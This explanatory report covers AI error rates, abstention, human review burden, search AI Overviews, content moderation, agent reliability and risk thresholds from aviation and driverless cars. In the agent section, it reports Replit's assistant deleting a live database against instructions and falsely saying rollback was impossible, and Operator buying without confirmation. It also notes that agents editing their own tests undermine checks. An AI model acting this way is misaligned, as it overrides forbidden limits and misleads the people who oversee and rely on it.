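On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first by two points, but it makes almost three times as many errors as the other model. The ranking reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one. Both models score below zero under the penalties, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat them with a score of zero.

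The comparison may seem unfair because nobody told the models about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend stating the scoring rule in the question. When they ran SimpleQA without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and was less accurate than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%). When the instructions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%). So o4-mini's earlier lead seems to have come from more guessing rather than more knowledge.

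Stating a penalty didn't make models cautious enough, though. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

One simple safeguard was to have the model answer each question twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Judging by the published scores, when the question stated no rule, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but it lowers the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard by seven points, which gives the developer a reason to leave the safeguard out.

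It is less clear how much new scoring rules would change the models themselves. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that changing a benchmark directly affects training only where developers train on that benchmark. Developers can train models to be cautious without waiting for leaderboards to change. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer, which suggests that OpenAI had already done this to some extent.

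### Results from a test that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, such as law and health. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, which is a lenient threshold for a medical or legal product. Even so, only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

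The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, but Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reports a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which for GPT-5.5 was about 39%.

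A model can be better at holding back than at answering. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 was well behind its leading rivals in general ability but had a record-low hallucination rate of 22%. A later version lowered the rate to 17%, according to Artificial Analysis.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower rate for an unreleased Google model, which achieved 4.2% in November 2026 on a revised version of the test. This was the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the model answered exactly 45% correctly, it would get about 2% wrong and decline about 53%. The figure is provisional because it comes from a small news site and concerns a model that the public can't yet use. If it holds up, models have within a year become much better at declining to answer.

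A buyer needs to know what share of questions a model answers as well as its hallucination rate, because a model that declines everything has a rate of zero. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did better overall, declining 94% of the questions it should have declined and 4% of those it should have answered.

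Part of the proposed reform now appears in a prominent ranking. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. A model can now improve its overall score by declining a question instead of guessing.

### How much is left to check

For a company, the benefit of abstention is a smaller review burden, meaning the share of outputs a person must check to keep the remaining errors under a set limit. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured it for six kinds of paperwork in financial services, such as copying terms out of fund documents and screening names against a list. He ran four language models on each task in three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations:

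- The plain set-up only did the task.
- The citing set-up also cited a passage for each item, stated its confidence, and declined if the document didn't support an answer.
- The self-checking set-up did the same and then compared its output with the source and corrected it.

Fifty-seven configurations passed a demonstration, which required getting one case completely right once. Only 32 of these also met Ahuja's standard for production, which required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats, identical output each time, citations that occur in the source, and confidence that is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Accuracy was a factor in 22 of the 25 failures, so the demonstrations were misleading mainly because one correct case is weak evidence about the rest.

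Ahuja then calculated how much a reviewer would have to check to keep errors at or below 1%. He chose a confidence threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The reviewer would have to check 100% with the plain set-up, 49% with the citing set-up and 44% with the self-checking one. The self-checking set-up took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain one.

The 100% figure results partly from how he defined the problem. The plain set-up produces no confidence scores, so his method gives reviewers no basis for skipping anything. But every configuration copied the terms from fund documents without error. A team that had measured this would probably spot-check that task and concentrate on harder ones, such as checking whether an account balances. Confidence scores would then save less than half of the work.

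Errors also exceeded the 1% limit in 3 of 20 citing configurations and 4 of 20 self-checking ones, even though a threshold had kept them within it on the first half of the cases. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake in the outputs they check. The citing set-up got 5.2% of items wrong. If unreviewed errors made up 1% of all items and reviewers caught 80% of the remaining errors, about 1.8% of items would stay wrong.

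The study is a small preprint by a single author, and he acknowledges that the production standard reflects one practitioner's view. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents that are cleaner than real ones. One of his answer keys was wrong at first, so two models lost marks for correct answers. Confidence scores and citations plausibly reduce checking, but a company shouldn't rely on the 49% figure when budgeting.

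Citations can also give false reassurance. Ahuja checked that cited passages occurred in the source, but a passage can be real without supporting the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions with web search. Its error rate was 7% on whether the cited source existed and 29.5% on whether the source supported the claim. A reviewer who only confirms that a source exists would miss most of these mistakes.

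### When abstention fails

Abstention works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. In Ahuja's summarisation task, they barely did. A randomly chosen right item had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With scores like these, referring the least confident half of cases to staff removes about half of the errors but leaves the error rate in the other half almost unchanged. For the hypothetical system that gets 70 forms in 1,000 wrong, staff would check 500 forms and the other 500 would still contain about 35 errors.

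Good calibration doesn't solve this problem. If a system gets 7% of forms wrong and gives every form 93% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which forms to refer. An overconfident system that ranks the forms in the right order, as naive Bayes usually does, is more useful.

Unfamiliar inputs can produce wrong answers with high confidence. A recogniser that can choose only among ten digits has to label a smudge as one of them. LeCun and colleagues gave their cheque reader an extra category for rubbish and trained it to reject pieces of ink that weren't characters. This helps with the kinds of rubbish in the training data but may not with others.

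Language models have similar trouble with rare facts. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, but consistency checks still miss some errors. When GPT-5 declined every question on which its two answers were inconsistent, about a quarter of its remaining answers were wrong.

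A team should test the confidence threshold on unusual inputs as well as typical ones. After release, it should keep sending reviewers a small random sample of high-confidence outputs. If reviewers see only the low-confidence cases, nobody will find out how many confident answers are wrong.

Too many referrals can also overwhelm the staff. Suppose an office receives 10,000 forms a day and the system refers 17% of them. At two minutes each, the 1,700 referrals take about 57 hours to review, which is roughly a seven-hour day for eight people. If a redesigned form lowers the system's confidence and referrals rise to 31%, the office needs 15 people. Eight reviewers would either fall behind by about 1,400 forms a day or hurry and probably miss more mistakes.

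Two minutes may be too little anyway, because referred cases are harder than average. Some of the digits that Le Cun and colleagues' system misread were ambiguous even to people. A team should time its reviewers on cases the system would refer, not on a random sample.

A manager can clear the backlog by lowering the threshold, but this releases doubtful outputs unchecked when the system is performing poorly. The team should decide before release what to do when the queue is full. If a late answer does little harm, the forms can wait. If delay is dangerous, as with urgent hospital scans, the product needs spare reviewers, and the team should include their cost when deciding whether to release it.

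## Choosing whether the system ranks, suggests or acts

A confidence score can determine both whether a person sees a case and how much the system does with it. The system might list options, propose one, or act. The less a product leaves to the user, the more often it has to be right, so a system that is too inaccurate to act may still be good enough to make suggestions.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

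Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave a rule for this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something. Based on p, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar with the appointment filled in.

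Horvitz gives each option one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't. The expected utility of acting, for example, is

$$eu(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted}),$$

and the system should choose the option with the highest expected utility. LookOut came with default values, which users could change. The values in this table are hypothetical and give the user's time in seconds, so the best option is the one with the lowest average.

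| Option | Cost if wanted | Cost if unwanted | Average at p = 5% | Average at p = 50% | Average at p = 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 55 | 0 | 2.8 | 27.5 | 49.5 |
| Ask | 10 | 5 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Act | 5 | 25 | 24.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 |

Compared with doing nothing, asking saves 45 seconds if the user wants an appointment and wastes 5 if they don't. If p is the probability that they want one, asking is better when 45p > 5(1 − p), or when p is above 10%. Acting saves another 5 seconds if the user wants the appointment but wastes another 20 if they don't, so it is better than asking only when p is above 80%. LookOut should do nothing below 10%, ask between 10% and 80%, and act above 80%.

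If LookOut couldn't ask the user, it should act whenever p was above 33%. A quick question therefore removes most of the reason to act on a guess. But if each question took more than about 17 seconds, LookOut should never ask.

The threshold for acting also depends on how much time a wrong action wastes. If an unwanted calendar window wastes 50 seconds instead of 25 because the user is concentrating on something else, the threshold rises from 80% to 90%. If the assistant also sends the invitation to colleagues, and a wrong one wastes 1,000 seconds of everybody's time, the threshold rises to 99.5%. The assistant should then ask in nearly every case, even though its guesses are no less accurate than before.

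An assistant can also take a smaller action. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the system is uncertain.

Like the cost-based thresholds earlier, the rule needs calibrated probabilities. Horvitz first trained LookOut on equal numbers of emails that did and didn't call for the calendar. If only one in ten emails called for it in real use, an uncorrected score of 80% would correspond to a probability of about 31%, and LookOut would open the calendar when it should have asked first.

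### Four forms of product

Each form of product also has a minimum precision of λ/(1 + λ), as given earlier, where λ is the harm from a wrong output divided by the benefit from a right one. The values of λ are again hypothetical.

| Form | λ | Minimum precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| A ranked list the user picks from | 0.05 | 5% |
| A suggestion the user accepts or rejects | 0.25 | 20% |
| An action someone can appeal or undo | 4 | 80% |
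| An action that is final | 99 | 99% |

Google's page of links is a ranked list with no single error rate, because a link that is useless to one person may be what another was looking for. The user filters the links by reading their titles and ignoring most of them. If each of the first five had only a 30% chance of being useful, independently of the others, the user would still have an 83% chance of finding at least one useful link, provided they could recognise it.

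GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. The programmer filters the suggestions by reading a few lines and carrying on typing if they don't fit. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) reported that users accepted nearly 30% of suggestions. This doesn't give an error rate, because users may reject correct code or accept code with bugs, but it shows that a product can be popular even though its users turn down more than two-thirds of its suggestions.

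When Meta automatically removes a post from Facebook or Instagram, the post's author can filter out mistakes by appealing, and has a strong reason to do so. Meta estimated in January 2025 that 10–20% of its removals might be mistakes. An appeal doesn't help much if the post was about an event that is over by the time Meta restores it.

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in 2025, could use websites and place orders for a user, including some that nobody can cancel. OpenAI designed it to request approval before such steps, and in the company's tests it did so in 92% of the cases where it should have. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a purchase that Operator made without the user's confirmation among its examples of agents failing in practice. If 5% of the orders such an agent tried to place were wrong, and it failed to request approval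 for 8% of the wrong ones, one order in 250 would be wrong and go through without approval, even if the user rejected every wrong order they saw.

Asking for approval turns a final action into a suggestion. A product that has to act without asking, such as a driverless car, needs a much lower error rate, because nobody can filter its mistakes.

### How web search moved from links to answers

Search engines used to list pages and leave users to judge them. In 2024, Google began putting an AI-generated answer, called an AI Overview, above the links. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020) had already described search engines turning into a kind of oracle. Users like direct answers because they save effort, but they give up the chance to compare sources. If an overview is wrong, users may not open any of the pages that could show them the mistake.

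*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without increasing users' reported satisfaction. People who don't open the sources are less likely to discover that an answer is wrong, although someone who has the right answer doesn't need to open them.

*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (Miami Herald, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." A link just below it led to a newspaper story about Hogan's death. The list of search results still let the man catch the mistake, but only because he read past the overview.

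#### Measuring the overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often overviews are right. Oumi used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions discussed in the previous section. Its software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages it cited. One AI model compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer key, and another checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

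But the answers became harder to check. The share of correct overviews containing something their sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi reports that only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported. A single unsupported detail was enough to fail an overview, even if the source supported the main answer, so readers may have been able to confirm the main answer in some of the other 61%. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one it used for checking, so it benefits if people think AI answers need checking.

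Google's spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google built are within about three percentage points of each other, which addresses the errors but not the difference from real searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening, so overviews may well do better on ordinary searches. It adds that Oumi didn't test whether people would have got more right answers from the links alone. Without that comparison, the 91% figure can't show whether moving from links to overviews left users better or worse informed.

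#### How many answers are wrong

Journalists multiplied the error rate by Google's volume of about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour. Their totals differ mainly because they made different assumptions about how many searches show an overview.

| Share of searches with an overview | Share of overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per hour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
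| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |

The first row matches the figure in TechSpot. The second matches the 225 billion wrong answers a year in Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*. The third uses data from Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Half of the searches were about sport, so they don't represent everything people look for. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. All three rows use an error rate from a test of hard trivia.

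The true number of errors is probably in the millions an hour, but a large total doesn't show that the product is harmful. One overview got the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum wrong by one year, for example, which matters to very few people. A team deciding whether its system should answer directly should break down the errors by consequence.

#### Whether the answers match their sources

Xu and colleagues also divided the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The sources contradicted 2.7% of the claims, disagreed with each other about 1.4% and didn't address another 7.0%. An average overview had 13 claims, so if errors were spread evenly, about 30% of overviews would include at least one contradicted claim. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster.

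By this count, sources supported 89% of claims, while Oumi found support for only 67%. The questions were different, and Oumi compared claims only with the cited passages, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Support somewhere on a long page is less useful to a reader in a hurry, so the lower figure may be closer to what a quick check would confirm.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested health questions, where mistakes can do more damage. In September 2026, they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. After correcting for their checking software's mistakes, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although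 none of its sources gave that advice.

When physicians had listed a specific false or dangerous claim that an answer should avoid, 22.2% of overviews made such a claim. This rate doesn't apply to all health searches, because it covers only questions with a foreseeable error. The questions were also much longer than typical searches, with a median of 31 words, and a language model did the marking. Even so, direct answers to medical questions are hard to defend if they make foreseeable errors this often.

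Google has said that it shows overviews only when it is highly confident in their quality, and that it withholds them for sensitive or dangerous topics. This works like Horvitz's threshold for acting, with the list of links as the fallback. Xu and colleagues got overviews for only 7.5% of trending political searches, which is some evidence that Google does withhold them. But Agnoli and colleagues' results suggest that the threshold is too low for detailed health questions. Overviews for the questions they classed as high-risk were also more likely to have no citations (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions), so users had less help checking answers where a mistake could do more harm.

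Returning to links wouldn't remove every error. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were on average more credible than those on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues found the reverse for health on four of their six quality measures. For a health question, a team could show a short list of reliable pages with the relevant passage from each. The user would read a little more but could see where the sources disagree.

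### Moving the threshold for removing posts

Meta largely kept the form of its moderation but changed the threshold. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

With a precision of 80–90%, removals do more good than harm only if a wrongful removal is less than about four to nine times as bad as leaving up a post that breaks the rules. Most people would probably accept that for terrorist propaganda, but for rude jokes, many would say that removing a legitimate post is worse than missing ten offensive ones. It therefore makes sense to set different thresholds for different violations, as Meta decided to do. Meta kept scanning automatically for illegal and severe content, such as child sexual exploitation and fraud, but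 would wait for a user to report less severe violations. It would also require much higher confidence before removing anything automatically.

Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. This alone doesn't show that the system became more precise. If Meta went from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 with 75, mistakes would halve while precision stayed at 85%. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put its precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Kaplan's loose estimate in January implied 80–90%, so the improvement could be small.

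More harmful content also got through. Over the same two quarters in which mistakes halved, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of over a third. Meta attributed the increase in bullying to a spike in sharing in March, and the increase in violent content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

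All of these figures come from Meta, which chose the policy and measured its results. They are consistent with the trade-off expected from a higher threshold, but they can't show whether it was worthwhile, because that depends on how much worse it is to leave up an abusive message than to wrongly delete a post.

### Assistants and unattended agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does unattended. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A programmer reviews an assistant's code before using it, so a bad suggestion is mostly an annoyance, but when nobody reviews the output, every failure takes effect.

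Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that take 30 minutes each by hand, and an agent gets 90 of them right. The programmer spends five minutes checking each result, catches eight of the ten failures and redoes those tasks. This takes 740 minutes, compared with 3,000 for doing everything by hand, and leaves two mistakes. Letting the agent run unattended saves the 740 minutes but leaves all ten mistakes. Dropping the review is therefore worthwhile only if each of the eight extra mistakes is less harmful than losing about 93 minutes of the programmer's time. A formatting error in an internal report might be, but deleting a customer database would be far worse.

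This supports their argument for most serious work, but an unattended agent that succeeds 90% of the time can still be a good product if its mistakes do little harm. Errors also accumulate when tasks depend on each other. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten consecutive tasks right, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

#### Whether tests and rollback can replace the reviewer

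Programmers can object that they already run automated tests on new code and can undo a bad change by restoring the previous version (rollback). Human reviewers can get tired or trust the agent because it was right before, but tests run the same checks every time. If tests catch 90% of failures and rollback reverses every one they catch, a 10% failure rate falls to 1% without anybody reading the code.

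Automated tests also change which failures are easiest to handle. Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that fails on the same identifiable tasks each time, because people can fix those failures or avoid giving the agent those tasks. But when a good test is available, random failures may be easier to handle, because the agent can try again, whereas retrying would not help an agent that always fails on the same tasks. With a perfect test and a 10% chance of failure on each attempt, only one task in 1,000 would still be unsolved after three attempts.

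How many mistakes remain then depends on the test. If it catches only 80% of failures, 2% of the tasks pass on the first attempt with a mistake, and more attempts can't remove those mistakes. A test also checks only what somebody thought to specify. If the programmer forgot that customers in another country pay a different tax, both the agent's code and the tests may leave out that tax. If the agent is allowed to edit the tests, passing them is much weaker evidence that the code is correct.

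Rollback can restore files and data, but it can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. One failure Rabanser and colleagues list is a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The city could correct the chatbot, but it couldn't undo what a business owner had already done on the chatbot's advice. Test suites also can't cover every legal question people might ask.

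In another of their examples, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions forbidding it. The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, reported that the assistant then told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. So the objection was right that rollback could repair the damage, but Lemkin might have lost the data if he had believed the assistant. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which stops a mistake from reaching customers.

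The objection therefore holds for work that an agent does on a separate copy, with tests it can't change and backups it can't delete. Under those conditions, an agent with a 90% success rate can run unattended until the result is ready to release. The objection no longer holds once the agent can send messages, spend money or alter live records, unless software outside the agent's control holds each of those steps for approval. A team can let the same agent edit a copy of the billing code freely but require a person to approve every refund.

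## Setting a limit where nobody can filter the mistakes

A driverless car can't wait for a person to approve each time it brakes or turns, and a passenger who sees it heading for a pedestrian usually has no time to stop it. The residual error rate then equals the raw error rate, so the limit has to apply to the system's own errors. A regulator or developer can choose an absolute number, require the system to do better than people, or base the limit on how much risk the public will accept.

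### Absolute targets

#### One failure per billion flight hours

Aviation regulators expect each possible catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once per billion flight hours, which is 114,000 years of continuous flight. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how British authorities arrived at this figure for Concorde in the 1960s:

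1. Severe accidents were happening about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, so the authorities wanted less than one such accident per 10 million hours.
3. Adding up the probabilities of every possible fault was impractical. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours.

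The target therefore began as a comparison with the accident rate of the time, and both the 10% and the 100 are rough guesses. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe, but it warns that its values are not goals for the accident rate. An airline with 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would expect a particular failure whose probability is right at the limit once every 333 years. If each aircraft had 100 such possible failures, all at the limit, the airline would expect one of them about every three years.

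Less severe failures have looser limits.

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---:|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

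To be approved, an aircraft must, with narrow exceptions, have no single failure that could cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. This is because estimates of such rare events are uncertain. The manufacturer may count on pilots to deal with a fault only after verifying that the aircraft warns them, that they will recognise the warning, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time.

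The limits depend on severity because many faults, including errors in an AI system, endanger nobody. Suppose a car checks ten camera images a second for pedestrians and misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of them. On a busy street that could mean 360 misses an hour, nearly all of them harmless because the car detects the pedestrian in the next image, a tenth of a second later. Misses are dangerous when enough of them occur in a row to delay braking. The 1% figure doesn't show how often that happens, because dark clothing that causes a miss in one image may also cause misses in the next ten.

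#### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, also counts only dangerous failures. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for systems that work continuously and another for systems that rarely have to act.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Share of failures when needed, occasional use |
|---|---:|---:|
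| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers work out which of the standard's levels a product needs from how often danger arises and how much harm they will tolerate. Suppose pressure in a chemical reactor becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the company will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail no more than once in 2,000 times it has to act, which puts it in SIL 3. If it also shuts the plant down three times a year for no reason, the company loses production, but these false alarms don't count against the SIL 3 limit.

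The distinction works well in a factory, where stopping is usually safe, but less well on a road. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, then tried to pull over, which is supposed to be the safe response when something goes wrong, and dragged her along the road.

A second difficulty with using SILs for AI is that the failure rates in the table are for random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. The standard deals with design faults mainly by prescribing careful development procedures. A trained model's mistakes are more like design faults, because a model that fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair will probably fail again in the same conditions. A developer can't calculate how often a model will make such mistakes from the reliability of its parts, and needs evidence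 from trials.

#### The British limits on individual risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, looks at the risk to a person instead of the reliability of a machine. The consultancy Risktec gives the usual limits on the chance of being killed by an industrial activity in a given year:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, the risk is intolerable.
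- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable for both.
- Between these limits, it is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, explain. A company has to make a further improvement unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

According to Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because people in the most dangerous jobs, such as mining and deep-sea fishing, already faced roughly that risk. This makes it a lenient limit for a modern oil platform. HSE developed its approach for nuclear power stations and has said that the same limits need not apply to every industry, because some risks are easier to accept than others.

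The rule for the middle range is the most useful part for AI products. A simple pass mark lets a developer stop improving a product as soon as it passes, but under this rule the developer would still have to fix a known fault if the fix were cheap. However, a limit on individual risk can still allow many deaths in total. If everyone in Britain faced a 1 in a million yearly risk of death from the same product, nearly 70 people a year would die.

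#### Why aviation's number doesn't suit cars

An absolute target can also be so strict that it keeps out a product that would save lives. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 cases of a human driver being involved in a fatal crash over about 222 billion miles of city driving, excluding motorways. That is one per 45 million miles, or one every 1.8 million hours at an average of 25 miles an hour.

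A regulator who allowed driverless cars only one fatal crash per billion hours would reject a car 500 times as safe as human drivers. The regulator would also be misusing a figure from aviation, where it applies to a single kind of system failure, not to all accidents. Driving already has a death toll, so it makes sense to ask whether driverless cars would reduce it.

### Comparison with people

#### RAND's argument for early release

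Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that driverless cars should be allowed on the road once they are slightly safer than human drivers. Their argument has three main premises, and a fourth that is easy to overlook:

1. Human drivers kill a lot of people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of 35,200 deaths on American roads in a single year.
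2. Each mile driven by a slightly safer car instead of a person prevents a small share of those deaths.
3. The cars improve faster once they are in wide use, because they encounter more situations.
4. Crashes after an early release don't delay the better cars that come later.

RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a model with 500 scenarios for how quickly automated cars spread and improve. Kalra and Groves compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions and over 30 years in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In some scenarios, it saved hundreds of thousands more.

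The fourth premise matters more than it may seem. Suppose there are 35,000 road deaths a year and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of all driving. They prevent 350 deaths a year, or 3,500 in ten years. Now suppose that cars that are 90% safer eventually do half of all driving, preventing 15,750 deaths a year. If a scandal over the early cars delays that stage by three months, about 3,900 people die who would have been saved, more than ten years of early release saved. Under the third premise, early release also brings the better cars forward, which could outweigh this delay, so the case for early release depends on which effect is larger. Researchers can use a model to work out what follows from an assumption about this, but not to establish that the assumption is true.

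#### Objections to releasing at slightly better than human

Total deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. If human drivers would have killed 800 vehicle occupants and 200 pedestrians, and driverless cars kill 600 and 300, deaths fall by 10% but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Pedestrians would bear more risk so that passengers could be safer. A regulator can prevent this by requiring an improvement for each group, although that takes more data.

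The human baseline is also open to dispute. Streetsblog (2026), which campaigns for alternatives to driving, called it "way too low" in a headline about driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes and everyone drives equally far, the other nine-tenths crash at only 56% of the average rate. A car that crashes 10% less often than average would then crash 62% more often than they do. The average is still the right baseline for estimating the effect on total deaths if the cars replace all kinds of driver equally, but not for telling a careful driver that switching to a driverless car would make them safer.

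Teoh and colleagues name two early crashes that damaged public confidence and ended the programmes responsible. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise closed its robotaxi service after the dragging incident. The rest of the industry kept going, so these cases show that a backlash is possible but not that it would cancel the benefits of early release.

Developers may also be able to improve cars without carrying the public, by using simulation, closed tracks and road tests with a safety driver. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation includes only what its designers thought of, and a safety driver can fail to catch a mistake, as happened in the Uber crash. Some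 learning on public roads is probably unavoidable, but that justifies only a small, gradual release, whereas Kalra and Groves were comparing policies for widespread use.

#### What the crash data show

Waymo publishes the most detailed data, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check, based on about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Their study had not yet passed peer review when it came out in July 2026. Both datasets exclude motorways.

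| Analysis | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
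| Teoh and colleagues | Police-reportable, with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |

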